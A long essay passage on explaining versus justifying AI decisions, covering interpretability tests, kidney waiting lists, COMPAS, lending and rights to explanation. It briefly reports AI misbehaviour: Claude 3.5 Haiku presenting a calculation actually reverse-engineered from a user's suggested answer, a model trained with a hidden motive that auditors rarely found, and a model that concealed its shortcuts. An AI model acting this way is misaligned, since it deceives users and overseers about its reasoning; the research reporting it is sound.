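The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before the reweighting, and posterior odds are the odds after it. A strength of 1 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. This raises a probability of 50% to about 88%, or one of 10% to about 45%. A negative strength means the neuron counts against the claim.

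Suppose half the borrowers in a bank's records defaulted, and a neuron has an activity of 2 for every defaulter and 0 for everyone else. The neuron then has a strength of 1 as a reason to believe that a borrower will default.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the idea on LeNet, a classic network that recognizes handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. In one test, they gave the network images of a digit and drastically changed the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit. This always changed the network's answer, except when the digit was 1. The result is only modest evidence, because a large disturbance could easily spoil a correct answer. In a harder test, they tried to make the network classify images of other digits as a chosen digit by changing the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the chosen digit. This worked about 60% of the time for most digits,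 but less often for 3, 4 and 9.

They also trained a network to have stronger reasons for its answers, which raised the success rate in the harder test to between 60% and 80% for every digit. In a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, changing a few neurons reversed the classification in about 98% of the cases it had classified correctly.

These interventions show that the chosen neurons influence the output, which the strength formula alone can't show. The formula measures only how a neuron's activity corresponds to the facts, so a neuron could score highly without affecting anything. In many networks, a programmer could also double a neuron's activity and halve the weights of its outgoing connections without changing any output. This would raise the strength of the bank's neuron from 1 to 2, but its role in the decisions would stay the same.

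Another difficulty is that the strength summarises a feature's activity over all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, but someone asking about 36 + 59 wants to know what the feature contributed to that sum. Suppose a feature has an activity of 2 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and 0 otherwise. Whenever the feature is active, the sum ends in 5. But across all pairs, a tenth of the sums end in 5, and the reweighting raises this to only about 20%, a strength of 0.41.

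A reason to believe that Lucie will default isn't by itself a reason to refuse her credit, because that decision also depends on how much risk the bank accepts. If fans of French film had defaulted more often in the bank's records, a neuron that detected them would count as a reason to expect a default, but that wouldn't settle whether the bank ought to use this evidence.

The method may be more useful for checking a whole lending system. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained networks to predict whether people in Alabama earned more than $25,000 or $50,000, and compared how strongly the output neuron supported a positive prediction for men and for women. At the $25,000 threshold, they were able to reduce the gap through training without making the network less accurate. A regulator could use a comparison like this to look for unequal treatment, though it wouldn't explain any single refusal.

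### Reasons of the whole system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that reasons belong to whole systems. We can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without understanding its program. Dennett called this "the intentional stance", and argued that to have beliefs and desires is just to be reliably predictable in this way. John Zerilli defended explanations of this kind for AI in "Explaining Machine Learning Decisions" (2022), even when no fuller account of the network's computation supports them.

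On this view, Claude answered 95 because the user wanted the sum and the model took the sum to be 95. This explanation is sensible and predicts the model's answers to thousands of other sums, but it doesn't show whether the model carried the one or used an estimate, because both methods give 95. The model's mistakes might show which method it used, since forgetting to carry gives 85, whereas a poor estimate could give 85 or 105. The researchers' interventions provide the same kind of evidence more efficiently.

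The intentional stance can produce uninformative explanations of credit decisions. "SmartCredit took Lucie to be a bad risk and aims to avoid bad risks" would fit every refusal the bank has made. An ascribed reason is useful to Lucie only if it predicts when the decision would have been different. If the bank's language model refuses borderline applicants only when the manager has left a hostile note, the best interpretation is that it is following the manager, even if its explanations cite their debts.

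Cappelen and Dever add that what a network's states are about depends partly on facts outside it, such as how people trained it. A feature that lowers Lucie's score might represent a risk of default, or only the kind of person that SmartCredit's human assessors disliked. Two networks with identical wiring could differ in what this feature represents, so tracing the wiring alone would not be enough to determine it.

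In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), David Chalmers proposed combining interpretation with an examination of a system's internals. He wants researchers to log the system's goals, beliefs and probabilities as they change. A log for the bank's model might record that it took the applicant's debts to be borderline, put the chance of default at 20%, and aimed to do what the manager wanted. The applicant would need the last entry. But Chalmers writes, in a passage quoted by Hornischer and Leitgeb, that "we don't yet have any broad and reliable techniques" for this. The English descriptions of internal states read a bit like such a log, though the test that produces them doesn't check whether "believes" or "wants" is the right word.

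In the addition case, it seems most natural to say that reasons belong to the whole system. If the model had a reason to answer 95, it was that 36 and 59 make 95, and the two paths are how it calculated the sum. But anyone who attributes a reason to a model should have to show that the reason fits the results of interventions as well as the model's ordinary behaviour.

### What a trace offers a forum

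A forum can use a trace without deciding whether the model has reasons. For example, a trace can contradict the model's stated account. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to calculate five times the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't do, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which the cosine was 0.8 and the result was 4, but the graph showed that it had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. Someone reading only the calculation would have taken it for an independent check of that answer.

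A trace can also help someone decide what to fix. If Lucie's score was low because of a false record, the bank should correct her file. If it was low because of a feature that responds to French film fans, the bank needs to change the model, and other customers may have a claim too.

Auditors can also find things they hadn't thought to look for. Anthropic tested this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that it had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, automated auditors found the motive less than 3% of the time. When they could read descriptions of the model's internal states, they found it more often, but still only 12% to 15% of the time.

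A trace that finds nothing wrong is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge about their method. Tracing also requires access to the model's internals, which a bank can deny to a customer, and a bank that traced its own decisions could publish only the flattering results. A regulator would learn more by choosing which refusals to trace itself and having an independent party repeat the interventions.

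## A kidney waiting list: justification without explanation

Tracing what produced a model's output is difficult and often fails. Babic and colleagues think people affected by an opaque model mainly need a good argument that the decision was right, rather than an account of what caused it. Their main example is Tom, who needs a kidney. There aren't enough kidneys for everyone on the list, so an automated system ranks the patients. It puts Tom 57th out of 100, and he demands to know why.

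### The argument

The hospital could run LIME or a similar program on Tom's ranking, but this would describe a simpler model instead of giving him the operative reason. It wouldn't reliably give him a good justifying reason either, because the program looks for a close mathematical fit rather than for what matters morally. For example, it might report that Tom's postcode lowered him 12 places, but that wouldn't establish that the original model had used his postcode, or that it should have.

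Babic and colleagues conclude that when a model is too complex to replace with a simple one, as with genetic data or full medical records, we can't obtain its operative reasons, even if we want them. People can still work out justifying reasons afterwards, because what counts in favour of putting Tom 57th doesn't depend on what happened inside the model.

They would compare Tom with the other patients by asking how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many years of good health he would gain. They might also set limits that apply whatever the consequences, such as a ban on considering race or religion. Babic and colleagues want people to do this reasoning because they doubt that a machine can decide which values should come first. If nobody can justify the ranking, Babic and colleagues would blame the people responsible for it.

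They don't want a justification for everything an algorithm does. Justifying each trade a bank's software makes would be pointless, but a patient who is refused scarce medical care may have a right to a justification.

Babic and colleagues also argue that trust doesn't require understanding. Doctors have recommended paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs that cuts patients' chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. People who understood this system would trust it less. That is true, but the example also shows why Tom might want an explanation. If the system were opaque, a patient with a red sports car could receive an excellent justification for a low place and never learn that the car had lowered it.

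### A queue that is hard to justify

Babic and colleagues don't accept every justification. They describe a queue in which the first 50 places go to White patients in their fifties in poor health, and the other 50 go to Black patients in their twenties in good health. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify the place given to Tom, one of the Black patients.

But there is a respectable argument for Tom's place on the list, which is that we should treat the sickest patients first. Babic and colleagues use this rule themselves in an example about a flu outbreak. Many people would reject it for kidneys because younger, healthier patients would probably get more years out of a transplant. But that objection makes Tom's place unjustifiable only if we have already chosen a different rule.

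They also consider whether a lottery could justify the queue, since a random process might be fair whatever the result. They think this could be acceptable for vaccines in an emergency, but normally not for organs. A fair lottery would put all 50 White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws, so nobody should believe that a lottery produced this queue. A lottery can justify Tom's place only if it actually happened. Any justification that appeals to the process therefore includes a claim about what produced the decision.

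### How real waiting lists work

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network sets the rules for allocating organs. Its committees include doctors, patients and donors' families. They publish proposals for public comment before the board votes, and anyone can read the final policy.

Under the kidney rules introduced in 2014, patients in the same priority group get one point for each year of waiting and four points if they have donated an organ. A past donor who has waited five years has nine points and ranks above someone who has waited eight years and has no other points. Patients whose immune systems would reject almost any kidney can get about 200 points, because a suitable one rarely becomes available.

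Babic and colleagues loosely based Tom's case on "continuous distribution", an approach that replaces priority groups with a single score. The US has used it for lungs since 2023. A quarter of the lung score depends on medical urgency, another quarter on expected survival after the transplant, and the rest on things like how hard the patient is to match. In the paper they cite, Theodore Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to help policymakers predict the effects of different weights. The score itself is a sum with published weights, so people can explain the real system's rankings as well as justify them.

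Published rules also make it easier to find a bad factor. Patients who aren't yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 on a standard scale. Until 2022, many hospitals used formulas that raised the estimate for Black patients, by about 16% in one common version. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 was given 20.9, and had to get sicker before building up any waiting time.

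The justification for the adjustment was that, in the studies behind the formula, Black participants had better kidney function on average than other people with the same blood test result. Critics replied that race was a poor substitute for whatever caused the difference. The network banned race-based formulas in 2022 and then told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the formulas had disadvantaged. By March 2024, more than 14,000 people had received credit for extra waiting time, averaging about two years.

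If an opaque model had learned the same adjustment, a hospital could have told each of these patients that others had waited longer. This statement would have been true and a good reason for their place on the list. Critics were able to attack the actual adjustment because it was printed in the formula.

### One decision, a rule or a whole system

The hospital could offer Tom a justification of his own place, of the rule for ranking patients, or of its use of the model.

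| What the hospital justifies | What it might tell Tom | What Tom still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| His place | The 56 patients above him would gain more from a kidney | Whether this is why they rank above him |
| The rule | Kidneys should go to the patients who would gain the most years | Whether the model follows the rule |
| The use of the model | Patients live longer on average than when doctors did the ranking | Whether it is fair to patients like him |

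Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, argue that institutions should justify the system and its rule, and justify individual decisions through them. Under their proposal, the hospital would publish four things:

- The model's goal, such as gaining the most years of life without racial bias.
- How developers turned the goal into something measurable, such as predicted survival after five years and equal error rates for Black and White patients.
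- How well the model performs, and on what data they tested it.
- Proof that the hospital applies the same model to everyone.

Loi and colleagues want the hospital's choices to be public so that people can criticise them. They don't expect everyone to agree. A doctor might object, for example, that five years is too short for judging transplants in young patients.

Their proposal also covers wrong predictions. Suppose the model predicts that Tom will gain only six years from a kidney, when he would actually have gained thirty. Loi and colleagues think his place can still be justified, because no model predicts perfectly and the hospital applied a justified rule consistently. They adapt this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people's shares of goods are just if they result from just institutions.

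The hospital would lose this defence if it made arbitrary exceptions. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allocates a scarce treatment by lottery, until a member of staff recognises the head physician's son and gives him the treatment. The staff can't defend this by pointing to the lottery, because the lottery didn't produce the decision.

In "Accountable Algorithms" (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a technical way to prove consistency. An institution would publish a kind of digital fingerprint of its program in advance, and could later prove that this program produced a given decision, without revealing the program. This method would expose the favour to the head physician's son, but not a program that marks down every Black patient in the same way. Loi and colleagues accept that consistency isn't enough, since an employer could consistently apply a discriminatory rule.

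### Whose standards count

In "Beyond Explainability" (2022), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue that a justification must refer to a standard outside the system, such as a law or an ethical principle. In Tom's case, that standard could be the national policy on kidneys. The hospital couldn't justify its decision by saying only that the model had worked as designed.

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) argues that an outside standard is not always necessary. In its view, a justification aims to win the reasoned agreement of the person who receives it. The hospital could try to win Tom's agreement by showing that the model is scientifically sound, that it complies with the law, or that it reflects values he shares. It could also discuss the decision with him and take his objections seriously, an approach the paper considers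 most effective when the two sides have different interests.

On their account, a justification may cite a standard that played no part in the system's design. They illustrate the danger of this with a company that automatically rejects job applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood. The company says it wants to support the local economy, but it may really want to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. Some of the people it rejects might accept the stated reason, but their agreement wouldn't be worth much, because they would probably withdraw it if they learned the real reason.

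There is little evidence on how people respond to justifications. Tajouri and colleagues discuss university admissions in France, where a single department can get 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period and often sends standard replies. The designers of the national admissions platform, Parcoursup, defend it as lawful, but rejected applicants mostly object that good students deserve the course they want, not that the platform is unlawful. In a 2019 survey, 27% of students called the platform unfair. The case suggests that a justification fails when it appeals to a standard the person doesn't share, though Tajouri and colleagues didn't test whether a different justification would have worked better.

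Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, cite a more encouraging study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019). People affected by an algorithm for distributing donated food helped design it, choosing how much weight to give to factors such as travel time and income. They became more willing to accept decisions that sent the food to someone else. But Tom hadn't helped choose the rule that applied to him, so the study doesn't show that hearing a justification would satisfy him. Kolářová and Schmude also warn that an institution could tune its justifications to please readers while its system discriminated, so they want people to get explanations as well.

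### Finding a reason for almost any decision

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, tested how easily a dishonest institution could do this. They used the records of 6,172 defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data, setting aside 1,235 as test cases. They looked for reasons to defend the decisions of four systems: COMPAS itself, one that ranked people by race, one that was always right about who would reoffend, and one that labelled people at random.

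A reason could cite up to three facts about a defendant's charge or criminal record, but not race, sex or age. It also had to be checkable against the other 4,937 records. For example, a reason could cite a felony charge and two earlier convictions only if people with that combination in those records had reoffended significantly more or less often than average. The program tried every combination, so some would pass by chance.

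| System | Decisions it could defend | Agreement among similar cases | Agreement if reasons can cite race |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 92% | 67% | 69% |
| Ranks people by race | 88% | 62% | 92% |
| Always right | 92% | 67% | 68% |
| Random | 83% | 50% | 50% |

The racist system could defend 88% of its decisions without mentioning race. For 69% of defendants, the program could find a reason for calling them high risk and another for calling them low risk. A defendant who checked the reason against public records would have found it true.

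Babic and colleagues would reject many of these reasons, since a correlation in old records isn't a moral argument. But a hospital could easily find moral arguments for different rankings. If one patient has waited longest, another is sickest and a third would gain the most years of life, the hospital can justify putting any of them first. Babic and colleagues see part of this problem when they object to a hospital that treats the sickest patients first, dislikes the racial imbalance that results, and switches to treating the poorest without saying so. A hospital that chose its rule after seeing each ranking would be making such a switch for every patient, so it should have to state the rule in advance.

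### Can audits replace explanations?

Babic and colleagues could reply that an auditor would catch the racist system by looking at many cases together. Zhou and Joachims's results partly support this. The table's third column shows how often people who fit a stated reason got the same decision as the person who received it. The racist system did only slightly worse than COMPAS, and even the system that was always right reached only 67%, because short reasons leave so much out. An auditor would therefore have no obvious pass mark to use. But when Zhou and Joachims allowed race in the stated reasons, agreement rose to 92% for the racist system and barely changed for the others.

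Auditors can run this test without the institution's explanation, as long as they have the cases and decisions. However, a system that ranks people entirely by race is the easiest to detect. If race moved Tom down by only five places, the pattern would be much weaker.

The audit also has to establish what the decisions depended on. Babic and colleagues suggest that race "should never enter into the decision-making calculus", which limits the factors that may influence a decision. To check whether the model respects this limit, an auditor could change the race recorded in Tom's file and rerun it. But the model might still be using his postcode or medical history as a proxy for race, and some of that history is relevant to a transplant. The auditor would have to separate the history's legitimate effects from its use as a proxy. This is a causal question, though the auditor may be able to answer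 it without understanding the model's internals.

Babic and colleagues' flu example raises the same difficulty. A hospital whose rule is to treat the sickest patients refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. White patients may really be sicker, in which case the rule might still be justified. Or the hospital's tests may be missing illness in Black patients, which could undermine the justification. Babic and colleagues say that whether the rule is justified depends on why the imbalance occurred, so in this case the hospital can't finish its justification without a causal explanation.

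The hospital would also need an explanation to fix the problem. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* points out that, outside AI, people typically use explanations to make sure they change the right part of a decision process. If the tests are missing illness, the hospital needs better tests, and changing the rule could make things worse.

If the hospital could state its rule precisely enough to calculate every patient's place on the list, it could use the rule and drop the model. The philosopher Scott Robbins made a similar objection in 2019. Babic and colleagues answer that we may know which factors are acceptable without knowing how to weigh them. For example, a law school might agree to consider only grades and test scores, and use a model to find the best combination. That is a fair reply, but the school could then publish the weights. Only a model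 with far more inputs, or more complicated interactions between them, would have to stay opaque.

They would probably also reply that human motives are hidden too. In the early 1960s, for example, a committee of anonymous members in Seattle decided which patients would get one of the few places on dialysis, considering things like net worth, education and churchgoing. When *Life* magazine described their work in 1962, many readers were appalled. Nobody could have been sure why the committee chose one patient over another, and an opaque model might well have been fairer. But the transplant network ranks patients by points they can look up, so they don't have to choose between a secretive committee and an opaque model.

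## Which purposes need the reasons actually used

Whether an account of a decision is good enough depends on what the person asking for it wants to do with it. Babic and colleagues would give Tom a sound argument for his place on the kidney list. Such an argument would be useless to a patient who suspects that her sports car lowered her place, because she wants to know what the system did with her file.

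In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) uses this idea to work out what institutions owe people. One example is Josef K. in Franz Kafka's *The Trial*. Police arrest him without naming a charge, and officials execute him a year later. He can't obey rules nobody has shown him, prove that he followed them, or object that they are bad. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things "informed self-advocacy", and argues that people have a right to the explanations it requires when they can't avoid an institution, such as a court or the credit system.

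On this view, people who want to influence a rule, or challenge how an official applied it, need to know the rule and the main reasons in its favour, which are justifying reasons. People who want to plan around the rule need a causal account of how to satisfy it. Vredenburgh thinks people in either group seldom need to know what motivated a particular decision. That holds for many purposes, but not all.

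### Checking results and finding forbidden grounds

Someone who only wants to know whether a result is permissible needs only justifying reasons and can ignore how the result came about. For example, Claude's account of carrying the one shows that 36 + 59 is 95, even though Claude didn't use that method. When several results are permissible, as with a kidney transplant list, justifying reasons do less to determine which one to choose, so the institution should commit to a standard before it sees the results.

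A justifying reason can't rule out that a decision was based on a forbidden ground. In the war crimes experiment, a causal account of what made the difference was enough for researchers to find signs that judges were responding to the defendant's character, which no opinion mentioned. The researchers didn't need to learn what any judge was thinking.

Vredenburgh points out that US employment law works in a similar way. Suppose a company hires 20 of its 100 White applicants and 12 of its 100 Black applicants. The Black applicants' success rate is 60% of the White applicants' rate. The federal agency that enforces the law treats anything below 80% as a sign of discrimination, and the company then has to justify its hiring practice, even if nobody has established what its managers were thinking.

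This method needs many decisions to compare. The challengers to Wilbur Ross's census decision had only that one decision, so they had no pattern to examine and had to expose his pretext with internal government documents. When a person makes a one-off decision, there may be no substitute for evidence of the reason they actually used.

### Correcting an error

When Indiana tried automating welfare decisions, it sent some applicants notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". In a passage that Vredenburgh quotes, state senator Vi Simpson explained that people used to call a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but "now they don't have anyone to call". Failing to cooperate may be a good reason to refuse someone benefits, but it doesn't tell applicants what they still need to provide.

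To contest a mistake in the facts, people need to know which facts the institution used and whether correcting them would change the result. CK had a clue that something was wrong because the firm's explanation didn't fit her refusal. Glenn Rodríguez found the mistake on his COMPAS form but couldn't show that it had affected his score.

If the mistake is in the rule, a general account of the rule may be enough to reveal it. Vredenburgh's example is Robodebt, the Australian system that averaged people's incomes over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. The system would assume the picker earned $1,000 every fortnight and conclude that they had claimed too much. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with irregular incomes could see what had gone wrong without an explanation of their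 own notices.

Identifying either kind of mistake doesn't require anyone to reveal a motive. But people may also need the justification for using a particular factor. Kyle Behm, an American who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs and was rejected for all of them after taking personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position wouldn't have known what to object to, because nobody had told them what the test was supposed to measure or why it mattered for the job.

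### Getting a different result and repairing the system

An applicant who wants a loan next year needs to know what would change the lender's answer. The two American lenders sent identical letters, though one required a good income or a long credit history and the other required both, so applicants couldn't learn this from the letters. The applicant needs a causal account, but it doesn't have to state anyone's reason or even describe the original refusal. A bank that had lost all its records could still promise to lend to her once her debts fell below a certain amount.

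Vredenburgh would tell applicants the lender's rules and what generally causes people to repay their loans. This information encourages people to become better borrowers rather than just look like better borrowers. But it wouldn't help an applicant whose file contains someone else's unpaid bill, since she may already be an excellent borrower.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk warns that even accurate personal advice gives the institution more power over the person who follows it. Some child protection agencies use software to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines parents learning from such a system that they could get their child back by moving house or quitting alcohol. They would have little choice but to obey, even if nobody could tell them why moving would help. The advice might work, but without knowing the reasons behind it, they would have no way to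 argue that it was unfair.

Engineers who want to repair a system also need to know what caused its outputs. The X-ray models that recognised hospitals gave many correct diagnoses that a shadow on the lung would have justified. A developer who relied on that justification would have left the fault in place. The developer can remove the hospital label from the images without deciding whether it was the model's reason.

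Predicting a system's decisions depends less on knowing the reasons it actually used. A surrogate model that gets the causes wrong can still predict well as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. Repairing a system depends more on knowing those reasons, because changing what it writes may not change how it behaves. A penalty that Google accidentally applied in training made a model write less about shortcuts, but the model still took them.

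### Assigning blame

How much blame people deserve depends partly on why they acted. A loan officer who refuses an application out of spite deserves more blame than one who misreads a figure, even if they send the same letter. Assigning blame therefore requires knowing the reasons people actually acted on.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, examine who, if anyone, is to blame when a model influences a decision. They imagine Herbert, a personnel manager whose software recommends rejecting April, a Black applicant. The software is biased against Black women, but its developers may have built the least biased system they could, and Herbert's company may have bought it because a trustworthy organisation had approved it. If so, nobody may deserve blame for discriminating against April. Baum and colleagues think this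 would be unfair to her and would give companies less incentive to be careful.

Letting Herbert make the final decision doesn't solve the problem by itself. On a common philosophical view, people are directly responsible for an act only if they can know what they are doing. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he cannot know that he is discriminating against her. Suppose he had independently put her among his top three candidates. The software may be biased, or its result may reflect something he missed, such as a tendency for people with her qualifications to leave quickly. Without an explanation, he can only guess whether his assessment or the software's is right.

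Herbert therefore needs the reasons the software actually used. A respectable argument for rejecting April, written afterwards, could hide the bias he is supposed to catch. He also needs to know how the software used each fact. In another version of the example, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. Herbert learns from the software's explanation that it would have recommended April without the bribe. Even if that is true, he can't tell whether the software counted the bribe against her or only stopped giving her credit for Yale.

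Baum and colleagues insist that explanations cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation. But they accept that many models are too complex for this, and suggest approximating those models with simpler ones, much as LIME does. This weakens their solution, because an explanation based on the simpler model might cite April's lack of experience when the original model had used her postcode. Herbert would then reject her in good faith, and nobody would be responsible for the discrimination after all.

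Herbert might also stop paying attention. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with help from software. Recruiters whose software was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose software was right 75% of the time, apparently because they put in less effort. An explanation can put Herbert in a position to take responsibility, but he may not read it.

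Explanations could direct blame away from the people who deserve it. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that software that appears to give reasons may look like an agent that acted on them. They combine evidence that people already blame software for harm with research showing that people assign more blame for acts that seem intentional. In one study they cite, people blamed software for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. They didn't test their argument with an experiment of their own.

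They add that advice on getting a better result may make rejected applicants look responsible for their rejections, and that developers could exploit both mistakes to protect themselves. The US government tried something similar when it suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in cancelling the humanities grants. An account meant to assign blame should therefore name the people who chose the software, set its task and relied on its output.

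### Power, authority and respect

A good reason for a decision doesn't give someone the right to make it. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. There is a good reason to pick it up, but anybody could have pointed that out. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constable any authority, because she can't prove that it appointed her.

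Lazar concludes that the public must be able to check whether the powerful follow proper procedures and have the right to decide. Much of what the public needs for this is a causal account of which rules officials applied, what evidence they used, who made each choice and who authorised them. An institution can record these facts without examining anyone's private motives, and Lazar uses this point to answer the objection that human motives are also hidden.

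But Lazar also thinks a community should know why officials act as they do in its name. A person who makes every decision by horoscope may do well without really running their own life, and a community that doesn't know why its officials act is in a similar position. The census case supports this stronger demand, because the Supreme Court rejected an adequate reason that it didn't believe was the real one.

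In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups and would revoke the visas of those it identified. Pamuk reports that about 1,400 students lost their visas in the first month and a half, without seeing the evidence against them. A student might be able to appeal if the department revealed which phrases had counted against them. The public would also need to know who had chosen the standard and why. Lazar thinks that officials owe explanations mainly to the public, and that its representatives can receive them in confidence when publishing them would do harm.

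Respect for the person affected is harder to define. Part of it is treating people as able to understand and answer a reason, which requires a justifying reason and a chance to reply. *Accuracy is not all you need!* cites philosophers who think fair procedures must let people be heard even when this doesn't improve the result. The other part is honesty. The loan officer's letter was disrespectful because he knew the debt ratio wasn't why he had refused. The people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected gave equally false explanations, but they weren't deceiving anyone.

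Respect therefore seems to require that the speaker give a justifying reason they sincerely believe was the one actually used, or admit that they don't know which reason was used. To be honest, a bank with an opaque model may have to admit that it doesn't know. That is better than a pretext, but it gives the applicant little to respond to. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., made this complaint after the city fired colleagues based on a secret scoring system. She asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

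| Purpose | Are justifying reasons enough? | What else the account needs | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that a result is permissible | Yes | Nothing, if the standard was clear in advance | Claude's sum |
| Detecting a forbidden ground | No | The factors that made a difference, or the decider's operative reason in a one-off decision | The war crimes appeal |
| Contesting an error | No | The facts and rule that the institution used | Robodebt |
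| Getting a different result | No | A causal account of what would change the next decision | The two lenders |
| Predicting and repairing decisions | No | A causal account, which needn't state a reason | The X-ray models |
| Assigning blame | No | People's operative reasons, and what they could know about the model's | Herbert and April |
| Showing that power is within its authority | No | A record of who decided and how, and officials' operative reasons when they act for the public | The census question |
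| Respecting the person affected | Only if sincere | An admission of ignorance where the operative reason is unknown | The swapped photographs |

### Reasons a model doesn't have

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, objects that people often want reasons that a model can't provide. Suppose a model refuses a mortgage because the applicant has a short loan history. The applicant may also want to know why loan history counted. It might show how responsibly people handle credit, or it might only pick out people who are already well off. A manager who had chosen the factor could say which, but a model that found a correlation has no such reason to give. Taylor compares asking for the model's reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on you.

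Baum and colleagues avoid part of this objection by using "reason" more loosely. For them, a fact can be a system's reason if it plays the right role in producing the output, even if the system isn't aware of anything. A reason in this sense is enough for Herbert, who needs to know what influenced the recommendation, but it doesn't tell the mortgage applicant why her loan history should matter.

The objection that a model's decisions have causes but no reasons is weaker once we separate the purposes an explanation serves. To contest an error, reapply or repair a system, people need to know only which factors made a difference to the decision. Someone who wants to know why a factor should count can ask the people who use the model to justify counting it.

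Taylor also doubts that we can reliably identify even the factors that the most complex models use, and recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to act. This works well for finding unfairness across a population, but Taylor admits that it is unclear how well it serves the other purposes. Rodríguez couldn't have learned from good average outcomes whether the mistake on his form mattered. Vredenburgh is stricter about decisions that can seriously harm people or deny them something they are entitled to. An institution shouldn't use an opaque system for these decisions if it leaves people no way to learn how to comply with its rules.

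### Whose reasons count

Even if a model has no reasons, people had reasons for building it, buying it and relying on its output. Taylor considers treating these as the model's reasons by proxy, but points out that companies often keep them secret too. Secrecy is easier to remedy than an absence of reasons, because a court can order a company to disclose the reasons it has.

However, people's reasons can't replace the factors behind the model's output. Blaming Justin Fox depends on his reason for cancelling grants, but that reason doesn't explain why ChatGPT linked a Dutch colonial house to DEI. The people restoring the house would need that explanation to contest the label.

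One solution is to design the process so that a person makes the decisions people are likely to contest. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays any claim it scores above a threshold. An employee assesses the rest without using the software. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get the reasons of the person who rejected it, and the insurer doesn't have to explain the software to them.

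But the software decides which claims employees examine. Suppose two neighbourhoods each submit 100 equally good claims. The software pays 60 from the first and 20 from the second, and sends the rest to employees, who reject a tenth of them. That makes four rejections in the first neighbourhood and eight in the second. Each rejection could come with a sincere and sound reason, and no claimant could discover the difference between the neighbourhoods from their own letter. Someone would have to test the software to find out why it sent twice as many of the second neighbourhood's claims for review.
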